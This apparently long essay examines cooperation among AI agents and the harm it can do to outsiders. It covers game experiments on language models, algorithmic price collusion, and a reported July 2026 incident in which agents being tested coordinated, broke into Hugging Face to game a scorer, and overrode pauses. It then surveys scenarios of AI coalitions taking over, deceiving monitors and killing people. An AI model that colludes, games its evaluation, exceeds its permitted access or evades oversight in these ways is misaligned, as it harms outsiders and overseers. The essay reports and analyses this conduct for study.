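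In one of the games, players log a shared forest. A player who holds back takes half of an equal share of the trees, and one who doesn't takes the whole share. If everyone holds back, half the forest remains and it grows back completely by the next round. If half of the players hold back, a quarter remains and the forest recovers to only five-eighths of its original size. If nobody holds back, no trees remain and the forest never recovers.

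In another game, each player can pay 1 into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. A player gets back 0.50 of each 1 they pay in when the group has 4 players, and about 0.03 when it has 64.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who occasionally copied the model and instructions of someone who had earned more. When groups were large, the population ended up mostly selfish and poor. Selfish players always earn more than cooperative ones in the same group, but when groups are small, some have many cooperators by chance, and these groups do well and attract imitators. Large groups all have similar shares of cooperators, so this advantage disappears.

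The researchers define social welfare as the sum of the players' earnings. Their model doesn't include anyone who lives beside the forest or drinks from its stream. If it did, selfish play would harm those people too, as it harms the people who breathe the gas that no AI system can send elsewhere.

In a collective-risk game, players pay to prevent a disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account held 120 units at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If not, a disaster wiped out their savings with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

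An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player 20. If nobody pays and the risk is 10 per cent, each player keeps 36 on average, so paying leaves the group worse off. Paying becomes worthwhile for the group once the risk exceeds 50 per cent. But four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several models could correctly identify which choice paid better but hardly changed what they did.

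The disaster in this game destroys only the players' savings. Suppose it would also cost a nearby town 2,000 units. At a 10 per cent risk, the town would lose 200 units on average, while preventing the disaster would cost the six players 96 units more than it saves them. Agents that pay out of habit would save the town even if they never considered it.

An owner could remove that protection with one sentence of instructions. In another version of the experiment, Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. Most models then paid less when there was no risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, as a self-interested player should. A group of such agents would save the town only when the danger to their own savings was great enough.

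The habit is also fragile when two different models share a group, where one player that stopped contributing in the last round often made the whole group miss the target. Huynh and colleagues also simulated owners who switch to whichever model earns more. Within a single group of six, the model that contributed least won out. When the researchers drew groups of six at random from a population of thirty, a model that contributed exactly its share did better at moderate and high risk. This does not contradict Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups rather than the population.

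### Agreements that count only the players

Cooperation was most reliable in experiments that let agents make binding commitments. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played four games in which each player does better by being selfish, even when that is worse for the group. At first, all six were selfish throughout. The researchers then added one of four devices: repeated play with the same partner, a public record of past behaviour, a mediator, or a contract.

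In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract could require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the victim 2, leaving the defector with 1 and the victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can achieve the same result by cooperating for both players if both let it decide, and defecting for a player if only that player does.

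Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards whatever earned more, these mechanisms produced even more cooperation, whereas cooperation falls under the same pressure when the games are played without them.

All the payoffs in these games go to the players, so cooperation is good for everyone in them. If a bystander lost 5 whenever both players cooperated, her loss would exceed the 2 that the players gain between them. The same contract would still work, because her loss appears in neither player's payoff.

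None of the AI experiments described here has a passive bystander who loses something when the players cooperate. The pricing experiments do have victims, the customers, but these are only a formula for how much people buy at each price, so the experiments were not designed to test whether agents spare a person they know they are harming.

### An experiment with a bystander

A small version of the pipe example could test this directly. Three agents each run a factory that produces one bag of dust per round. A bag left on the shared site costs each of the three agents 2. The producer can instead pay 3 to pipe it to a bystander, which costs the bystander 10, or pay 4 to fit a filter, which harms nobody.

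| What all three agents do | Each agent loses | The bystander loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dust on the site | 6 | 0 |
| Use the pipe | 3 | 30 |
| Fit filters | 4 | 0 |

As in the larger example, selfish agents leave the dust on the site if each acts alone and use the pipe if they can make a binding agreement. Agents that care enough about the bystander install filters, which cost each of them 1 more than the pipe. Raising the filter's price step by step would show how much they would give up to protect the bystander.

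Some groups should play with no way to make agreements, and others with contracts or a mediator. In another version, one agent should run all three factories. If that agent fits filters but three agents who negotiate choose the pipe, negotiating has weakened their concern for the bystander, as coordination seems to have done among Bland and Nikiforakis's players. A version in which the pipe ends in an empty quarry would test whether the agents understand the costs, since agents who do should use the pipe.

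The description of the bystander should also vary. Wang and colleagues' results suggest comparing bystanders described as an AI agent, as a human, and as someone who claims to be human but cannot prove it. Chen's results suggest showing some groups a record of earlier rounds in which other agents used the pipe, and showing other groups a record in which those agents fitted filters. To make the harm real, the bystander could be a volunteer who starts with £50 and loses some of it with every bag. People should play the same game, because the agents' choices mean little without a human result to compare them with.

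Who is watching would also matter, as it did for Güth and van Damme's proposers. Half of the groups should therefore play in front of an observer who can shut the pipe, and the other half unobserved.

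## What AI systems already in use have done together

German petrol stations and American landlords were using software to set or recommend prices for real customers years before researchers put language models into simulated markets. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents harmed outsiders in a different way, by breaking into the systems of a company unrelated to their assigned task.

### Petrol stations in Germany

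Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. It suits them because petrol prices can change several times a day. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the gap between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays for it.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices, and counted stations with such changes as adopters. Most of the changes came around the time the software went on sale, which suggests that the method mostly found the right stations. It may also have picked up a few that had only hired a more active manager.

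Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local trade was already improving. The researchers therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a national brand is unlikely to choose its software because of conditions near one station. The estimate would still be wrong if adopting brands also did something else at the same time that raised margins, such as renovating their stations.

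In a working paper from 2020, Assad and the same team reported that the software raised margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. If each station had been making 10 cents a litre, the 28 per cent rise would add €1.40 to the price of a 50-litre tank. In a 2023 version of the paper, which Harrington (2024) quotes, margins in markets with three stations rose only if all three had the software.

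The extra margin seems to come from how the programs respond to each other, because the software did not help stations with no competitors or stations whose only competitor had not adopted it. Both should have gained if the software only predicted demand better. This result also fits the laboratory finding that a seller that behaves differently from the others can keep prices down.

The data can't show what the programs were doing. They may have learned to match each other's price cuts, or the same company's software may have applied the same rule at both stations. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand had acted anticompetitively. They also couldn't force a station to undercut its neighbour, as Tran and Yu did in their copied markets, so nobody knows whether a station that did so would have lost money.

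### Rent software in the United States

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the US government alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage private data, including the rents tenants had actually agreed to, discounts, occupancy and lease end dates. The government alleges that one pricing model then used the data to advise all of them.

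Suppose two landlords on the same street each have ten empty flats. Neither knows how many the other has, so each may cut rents in case the other fills its flats first. A program that has both figures can advise both landlords not to cut rents yet, so tenants don't get the lower rent.

People also allegedly did some of the coordinating. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage's software had features that limited rent reductions, and the company hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

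The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported. It must stop using competitors' private data to work out current rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. A federal judge approved the terms in May 2026, although WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. In July, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 rental units, became the fifth defendant to settle with the Justice Department.

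Renters began filing their own lawsuits in late 2022. On 15 October 2026 a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. Anyone who rented from a landlord using the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim a share, according to FOX 4's *Texas renters*. If three million people claimed, they would receive an average of about $120 before legal costs.

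The court in the RealPage rent-pricing lawsuit dismissed the claims only against the companies that had settled. Realtid reports that the case continues against RealPage and the other remaining defendants, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled.

The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court that approved the payments did not rule on the allegations. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more, so the payments are weak evidence of guilt. They also don't measure how much rents rose. In Germany, the rise in margins was measured, but there is no evidence of an agreement.

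The remedy in the American case, which cuts off the private data that landlords pooled, would probably not have helped German drivers. Petrol prices in Germany are public, and a program needs only those prices to follow a competitor. Rules against sharing data can stop one way of coordinating but still leave programs free to react to public information.

In both countries, firms used the programs, kept the extra profit, and could stop using the software. RealPage's program comes closest to the merged AI system that Wei Dai described, since one model advised many rivals and didn't depend on trust between programs. But the program didn't choose its clients or the purpose of its advice. If it kept rents high, it did so as the tool of a coalition of landlords.

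### Agents that joined an attack

The agents in the July 2026 incident had less direction from people. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a test program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

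About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that can't succeed alone has the most to gain from working with others. But agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the others, so the figure doesn't prove that they would have refused to join.

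The agents had worked out the hidden codes early on, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended weakness. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions, though it too describes agents that carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. Either way, they wanted a better score. They were wrong about how to get one, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the code, and they could have passed with the codes they already had.

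Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data. The agents also took control of an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The break-in counts as an attack rather than a side effect because the agents' plan depended on getting into Hugging Face's systems. The company's repair bill was a side effect, since it brought the agents nothing. The incident harmed data and computers, not anyone's air, water or food. It is evidence that agents will sometimes harm an outsider for a small gain, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a famine for a large one.

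### What the agents gave up for each other

Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left. One agent believed it was already disqualified, and a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that its experiment could save hundreds.

An agent may need very little concern for others to make such a sacrifice. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 3 between them, so it will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own. An agent with more to lose could decide differently. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its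 own shortly before finishing. It put the risk to its task at more than 10 per cent, and the chance that the trick would be needed at less than 5 per cent.

Yadav and colleagues had found that copies of OpenAI's o3 withheld information even when they lost nothing by sharing it. The agents in July shared readily, likely in part because of their training. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes they carried the habit over to situations where it had not allowed communication. Training could therefore determine whether copies of a model form groups at all.

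The agents also had an easier problem than most of the coalitions described so far, because a trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for everyone and one agent's pass took nothing from another's. A newcomer therefore took almost nothing from the group and might bring something useful, unlike a fourth member of the electricity pool. The agents never had to agree on how to divide a limited gain, which is the step that fails in the garbage game and the laundry example. METR found a few small trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another in return for the same favour, but the group as a whole had no joint payoff to split.

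The group was loosely organised. Agents claimed pieces of work, asked others to hold off and gave them a chance to veto plans. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July at least 19 agents had posted keys for this purpose, but METR found one that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

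These methods show that agents can invent ways to trust each other when they need to, but not that these agents could have spent months keeping an agreement that required sacrifices. Most of the group had stopped running by early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI later took the research model out of use. The outsiders in this case were able to defend themselves, unlike those in the example of the fourth yard.

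### What happened to their scruples

Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was wrong. A few left for that reason. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would mean deceiving a real person. OpenAI also describes agents that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent soon joined in. They reasoned that the results would help everyone look for a way round the scorer, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it doubted it had permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

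Bland and Nikiforakis saw something similar in people, many of whom stopped protecting a bystander once they had to coordinate with a partner. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without contact, so there is no such comparison for them. Some might have attacked Hugging Face on their own, but METR thinks the group reached results that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. Once the first agents had made progress, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. So cooperation probably made the harm larger and faster.

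OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that giving a model the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which it tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its monitoring of the models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both findings are OpenAI's assessments of its own products.

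METR's investigators acknowledge several limits to their account. They had six days on site and some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

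The behaviour occurred in more than one week. OpenAI traced the first message of this kind to a training run on 12 May, and METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

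## Arguments about coalitions of far more capable AI systems

Hugging Face could block the attacking agents, and OpenAI could retire the model behind most of them. People might not be able to do either to AI systems much more capable than themselves. No such systems exist, so writers who expect them rely on game theory, history and invented scenarios. These writers disagree about whether the systems would side with one another against people, and about what would be left for people if they did.

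### Rivals who meet more often

Some researchers hope to keep powerful AI systems in check by setting them against each other. If the systems have different goals, each should be willing to report or oppose the others for a reward. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, thinks this would fail even if the systems had more to fear from each other than from people.

Ruthenis argues that each extra round of talks gives those present another chance to shift the terms in their favour. He illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want. The tribe's leader offers to help one nation lure the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the leader. At one meeting, an envoy hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in another dispute. The other nation grows suspicious,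 which makes the trap less likely to work, and eventually makes a better offer of its own. The nations then divide the land between them.

He also accepts some stronger claims. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices without talking to them. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. But he thinks people would lose out even if none of this happened.

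The bargaining models support part of Ruthenis's argument, because whoever makes the offers tends to do better than whoever can only respond. But frequent talks between rivals can protect a weaker party. In 1896 Britain and France, which had colonies on either side of Siam (now Thailand), agreed to keep their troops out of its central region. Siam gave up a great deal of territory to both but stayed independent, partly because neither empire wanted the other on its border. A weak player can likewise survive among strong ones if the strong ones fear being next. Faster talks remove that fear only if they also help the strong players trust each other's promises, so his argument is most convincing for systems that can inspect each other or merge.

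### Can people arrange for AI systems not to collude?

In a 2022 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people can use very capable AI systems without letting them collude if the systems' roles, information and incentives differ. For example, one system might design a vaccine, a second might look for faults in it, and a third might earn a reward for finding each fault that the second missed.

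Drexler also objects to treating every capable system as an agent with lasting goals. A language model learns to predict text, and it can imitate a schemer without being one. He would use such systems for limited tasks, such as engineering design and mock attacks, to build strong defences before anyone builds something more dangerous.

Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, people should not expect to have designed a situation in which the systems choose betrayal. The systems would need only something to gain together and some ability to predict one another, even if they disliked each other and had different goals. Two systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from cooperating, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build such a pair safely. He accepted that weaker systems might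 fail to collude, but asked what people could do with them that would prevent a stronger system from destroying the world six months later.

The chance that a plot stays secret depends on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose each of twenty systems has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 36 per cent if their decisions are independent, but 95 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Giving the systems different roles, information and incentives makes their decisions more independent, which supports Drexler's argument. But as Yudkowsky argues, this does not help if they can all predict that silence is to their advantage. The agents that left the attack on Hugging Face because they thought it wrong are mild evidence for Drexler's view, though this safeguard needs agents to raise the alarm as well as leave.

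### The agreement in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain relies on a system named Agent-4, which has almost no concern for what people want. The scenario compares this to most people's attitude to insects. Agent-4 secretly builds its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China's leading AI system also has goals that its makers did not intend.

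In the version in which nobody slows down, the two countries come close to war and then sign a peace agreement that is really a deal between their AI systems. The two systems create a joint system, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of both. By 2030 it is covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Once the remaining people get in its way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The lost prairies are a side effect of its expansion, but the killing is an attack, since its purpose is to remove people.

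The agreement rests on several assumptions:

- Two systems hold nearly all the power. With only two players, neither has a third party to turn to for a better deal, so the cycle of broken agreements in the garbage game can't start.
- Neither system cares about people.
- Each can check that Consensus-1 will serve its goals.
- Both governments trust the systems that advise them.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a sequel that changes some of the earlier scenario's assumptions. Three leading American companies are only a month apart in AI development, and one of them builds Elara-3, an AI that cares about people. Agent-4 escapes and allies itself with Deep-2, a Chinese system. They gather weapons but estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of seizing control.

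Deep-2 and Agent-4 therefore offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone, and Deep-2 will take half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter, which it will hold for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts, so two systems with an expected one-in-ten chance of winning end up with three-quarters of space. They can demand this much because Elara-3 minds the deaths a war would cause and they do not. An AI that cares about people may save them but get them a poor deal, because the other side can threaten them.

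Building trust between the systems is slow and disruptive in this story. They need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, and for the first few months the treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even afterwards they are not entirely sure that Consensus-1 will keep to the deal. In a note on the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

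People die out in the scenario where no system in the agreement cares about them, and survive in the one where the system with the strongest position does. Comparing the two is useful, but neither is evidence of how likely its ending is.

### Could people make a better offer?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised *AI 2027* in July 2025 for assuming that one AI's powers would grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improved. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit air filters and infection sensors in buildings. He estimated that cleaner air, early warnings and stronger immune systems could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20, or more.

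In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an essay Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments, Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would also have to build the defences. If the most capable systems all belonged to one coalition, they could build the defences against themselves badly or not at all. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

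Tom Davidson suggested that human experts could catch such sabotage by drawing up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and comparing it with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be a reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion.

Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with people's, would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three AI systems could instead help people defeat the other two and keep, say, 80 per cent of all future resources, rather than the third it would get by joining the other systems.

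An offer of 80 per cent is worth less than 80 per cent to an AI if the people making it might lose or break their word. Suppose the AI gives itself and its human allies a 70 per cent chance of winning, and gives people a 50 per cent chance of keeping their word. The offer is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 80, or 28 per cent, which is less than a certain third. It is better than a certain third only if the product of the two chances exceeds about 42 per cent. The other two AIs can also raise their offer, since they would lose everything if defeated. If they offered the first AI 60 per cent and kept 20 per cent each, even an offer of everything from people would be better only if the product exceeded 60 per cent.

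Davidson thought people had advantages in this contest. They could rely on courts and contracts, whereas AI systems plotting to seize power would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have less reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for the same reason. A single AI that sided with people could also inform on all the others, and only a few people would have to agree to pay it.

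Finnveden agreed that people should try to offer such deals, but didn't expect the deals to be reliable. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would offer AI systems a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. A small group of people would find it hard to grant an AI rights that a later government could not take away. He thought AI systems would try to make sure that each still had some power after the takeover, so that it did not have to rely on promises. Davidson conceded that sufficiently capable systems would become good at making deals, while people might not.

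Ruthenis raised a harder problem. People could not check whether an AI meant to keep its side of the bargain, and any tool it gave them for checking might be designed to mislead them. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. Agent-4 edits its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that human experts find the results ambiguous. Davidson hoped that some evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its data centre, would be plain enough for anyone.

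The outcome also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that needs only enough computing power to finish a single enormous proof would gain little from a second galaxy, so it might prefer a small guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on everything. An AI that values every star equally would turn down a guaranteed 1 per cent of the universe for a one-in-three chance of a third of it, which is worth 11 per cent on average. Offers from people would therefore work best on AI systems with limited goals, but a coalition of AI systems that want as much as possible would most need breaking up.

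### Would law among machines protect people?

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should prefer good law to shared values. He reasoned that AI systems would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that if the same law covered people, a system that robbed people would weaken rules it relied on itself. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the country respects their property. By this reasoning, people could live comfortably on their savings among machines with very strange goals.

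Hanson's argument resembles the formal result that players spare a weak partner for fear of being next. Both hold only if there are several AI systems of comparable power that cannot merge, and Wei Dai objected to Hanson that they might. The argument also requires the law to include people. European powers already had treaties with one another when they met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African territory, but no African ruler had a seat. Those rules reduced the risk of war between the Europeans but did nothing for Africans.

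Excluding people might not make the weaker AI systems fear being excluded themselves. A rule that only the strongest may own property would give each system reason to worry about falling below the line, but a rule that only machines may own property would not, because no machine could turn into a person. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains that opponents often limit a war by settling on points of similarity that each expects the other to respect, such as sparing each other's cities. He warns that AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, so they and people could find such points hard to agree on. This lack of similarity could also make it easier for a coalition of AI systems to exclude people.

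Even if the law covered people, it would also have to cover pollution. A farmer might keep her title to a field while a neighbouring smelter ruins the soil, unless she could sue for the damage and win. People who own nothing would also need a means of support that doesn't depend on property rights. A LessWrong commenter on the sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, imagines Consensus-1 enforcing ownership with robotic police, so that companies can buy rights to asteroids and sell the products to people. That works in the story because one of the parties that designed Consensus-1 was acting on behalf of people.

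Goldstein also describes how AI systems could come to need a government. They might begin with strikes and shared research, and later pay for police to protect them from hostile people and rogue AIs. He thinks conflict with people is likely, even though war is wasteful for both sides. Suppose the two sides are fighting over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so an equal split is better for both. But if the AI side's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year, it could then insist on at least 80. People who foresee this might choose to fight now for an expected 40 instead of accepting half and ending up with 20 at most.

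To avoid this, Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow, measure them better and let AI systems take part in democratic politics. His analysis applies to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He says it no longer holds once they are far stronger, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting humanity, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on anthills. In the example, AI systems that were certain to win without losses would have no reason to accept less than 100. Hanson's hope would then depend entirely on what the systems needed from each other.

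### Why cooperative reasoning owes people nothing

Some decision theorists think that very capable AI systems would cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. If each can predict the other well, each knows that betraying its partner would lead the partner to betray it too. A few people concluded that such a system would also leave humanity a small part of the universe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that this is a misunderstanding. In his view, the system cooperates because doing so helps it achieve its goals, and it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock would do the same thing either way.

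In one thought experiment, a person holds an AI in a locked box and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. The AI gains by keeping its promise only if people would otherwise have left it locked up. Let p be the chance that they release an AI that would keep its promise, and q the chance that they release one that would break it. An AI that keeps its promise gets half the universe with probability p, while one that breaks it gets everything with probability q. Keeping the promise is therefore better for the AI only if p is more than twice q. If people look at the code, understand little of it and decide to take the risk, p and q are equal, so the AI does better by breaking its promise and they get nothing.

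If people asked for a thousandth of the universe, p would need to be only about 1.001 times q. A modest request therefore requires much less skill at telling honest systems from dishonest ones. It still requires some, and a dishonest AI has a strong incentive to look exactly like an honest one.

Soares also thinks the AI would find it easier to manipulate its way out of the box. A rival AI from another laboratory, he adds, might accept worse terms from the first AI than people would, and win the deal in their place. People would also, he says, have to describe what they wanted precisely enough for an alien mind to build it. He argues that anyone who could read an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably build one that was kind without a promise. This last point is weaker than the others, because checking one promise may be easier than designing a whole mind. His main argument still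 holds. A coalition whose members reason this way would include people only if excluding them changed what the members got.

### Would some members care about people?

A coalition could also include people because one of its members wants it to. AI Futures Project expects that more companies at the frontier would mean a greater variety of AI systems, making it more likely that at least one is on people's side and that at least one isn't. If five companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of building a system on people's side, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Demski's remark about shared methods and data suggests that their failures would not be independent, so the real figure would be lower.

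In the example of the ten AI systems and the pipe, one member with a moderate conscience would change what is best for the group. Leaving a unit of dust on the site costs the ten members 10 in total. Piping it to the settlement costs them only 4.5 but does 20 of harm to the people there. If one member minded that harm a little over a quarter as much as those people did, piping would be worse for the ten as a group.

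The other nine might leave that member out, since they would get about 101 each by forming a coalition without it and using the pipe, compared with 50 each if all ten stayed together without a pipe. One caring member is enough only if the others need it, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 needed Elara-3's consent. If the systems merged and weighted each member's goals, a concern for people would count only as much as the member holding it could bargain for.

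The behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about coalitions of far more capable systems. The newest large models showed almost no favouritism in Chen's tests, which is encouraging, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident joined an attack that some of them recognised as wrong. *AI 2027* supplies no evidence either way, because its description of Agent-4's indifference is a guess. It acknowledges that experts have not agreed on what goals early systems of this kind would have.

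### Is it cheap to spare people?

The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A coalition that could build solar collectors in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone, and the loss would barely matter to an AI that gets less and less from each extra unit of resources. On this view, even slight consideration for people would be enough for them to survive.

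In the earlier examples, low cost alone was not enough to protect people. The coalition of five AI systems with a pipe uses it even though this saves only 0.5 on each unit of dust, and each unit does 20 of harm. A system with no concern for people will not spend even a trillionth of its wealth on them unless it gets something back. Low cost does reduce how much concern is needed, so the argument that AI systems will protect people because it costs them little is persuasive for a coalition in which some member cares slightly and has some say.

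The machines would also give up more by sparing people at the beginning than later. They would start with Earth's mines, factories and power lines, and a self-sufficient industry elsewhere may be decades away. If an AI economy growing by 50 per cent a year gave up half of its land and output so that people could keep theirs, it would reach any given size about 1.7 years later. That delay is trivial over a million years but could be decisive during a race, and Kokotajlo thinks a lead of six months might be enough for one side to win.

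Cooperation among AI systems could therefore help people in this case. Rivals that expected to lose everything by falling behind could not risk leaving the farmland alone, but a coalition whose members trusted each other could wait. It would have to place some value on waiting for people's sake, though, and the wait would be longer than the peace had lasted so far.

The coalition would also consider the risk that people, if left alive, could build a competing AI. Consensus-1 attacks in *AI 2027* when people become an obstacle, and engineers with a data centre would be a more serious obstacle than a town on land wanted for solar panels. In the sequel, the treaty that protects people also stops them from developing AI and later puts a speed limit on it. Sparing people would be less risky for the coalition if they could credibly give up the ability to build AI, but they would then also have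 less to bargain with.

### Would machines keep the planet cool enough?

A coalition might limit warming to protect its own data centres. Its members' interests would match people's at first and then diverge. Suppose each degree of warming gains the coalition 12, while the damage to its machines is 1 for the first degree, 2 for the second, and so on. The coalition would stop at 12 degrees. If people's losses were five times as large as the machines' and the coalition also counted them, it would stop at 2.

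These figures are invented, but the gap between them matters. Climate scientists have estimated that warming of 11 or 12 °C would expose the places where most of humanity now lives to spells of heat and humidity that people can't survive, even resting in the shade. Electronic chips routinely run at temperatures far higher than a human body could stand. How much warming a coalition would accept depends on the resources it needs for cooling. Better heat pumps or a move to the poles would increase the warming it would accept, just as a taller chimney removed the smelter's reason to fit a filter.

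Other conditions matter to people but not to machines. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so a coalition would lose nothing, and might gain, if the air held less of either. Even in a steady climate, people could not grow food on fields covered with solar panels.

A coalition of AI systems that wanted a cooler planet might still choose a remedy that suits only its members. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably lower temperatures faster and more cheaply than removing carbon dioxide, and it would help farms as well as data centers. But the carbon dioxide would remain, and the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. This would not harm the AI systems, but communities that live on fish and shellfish would lose much of their food.
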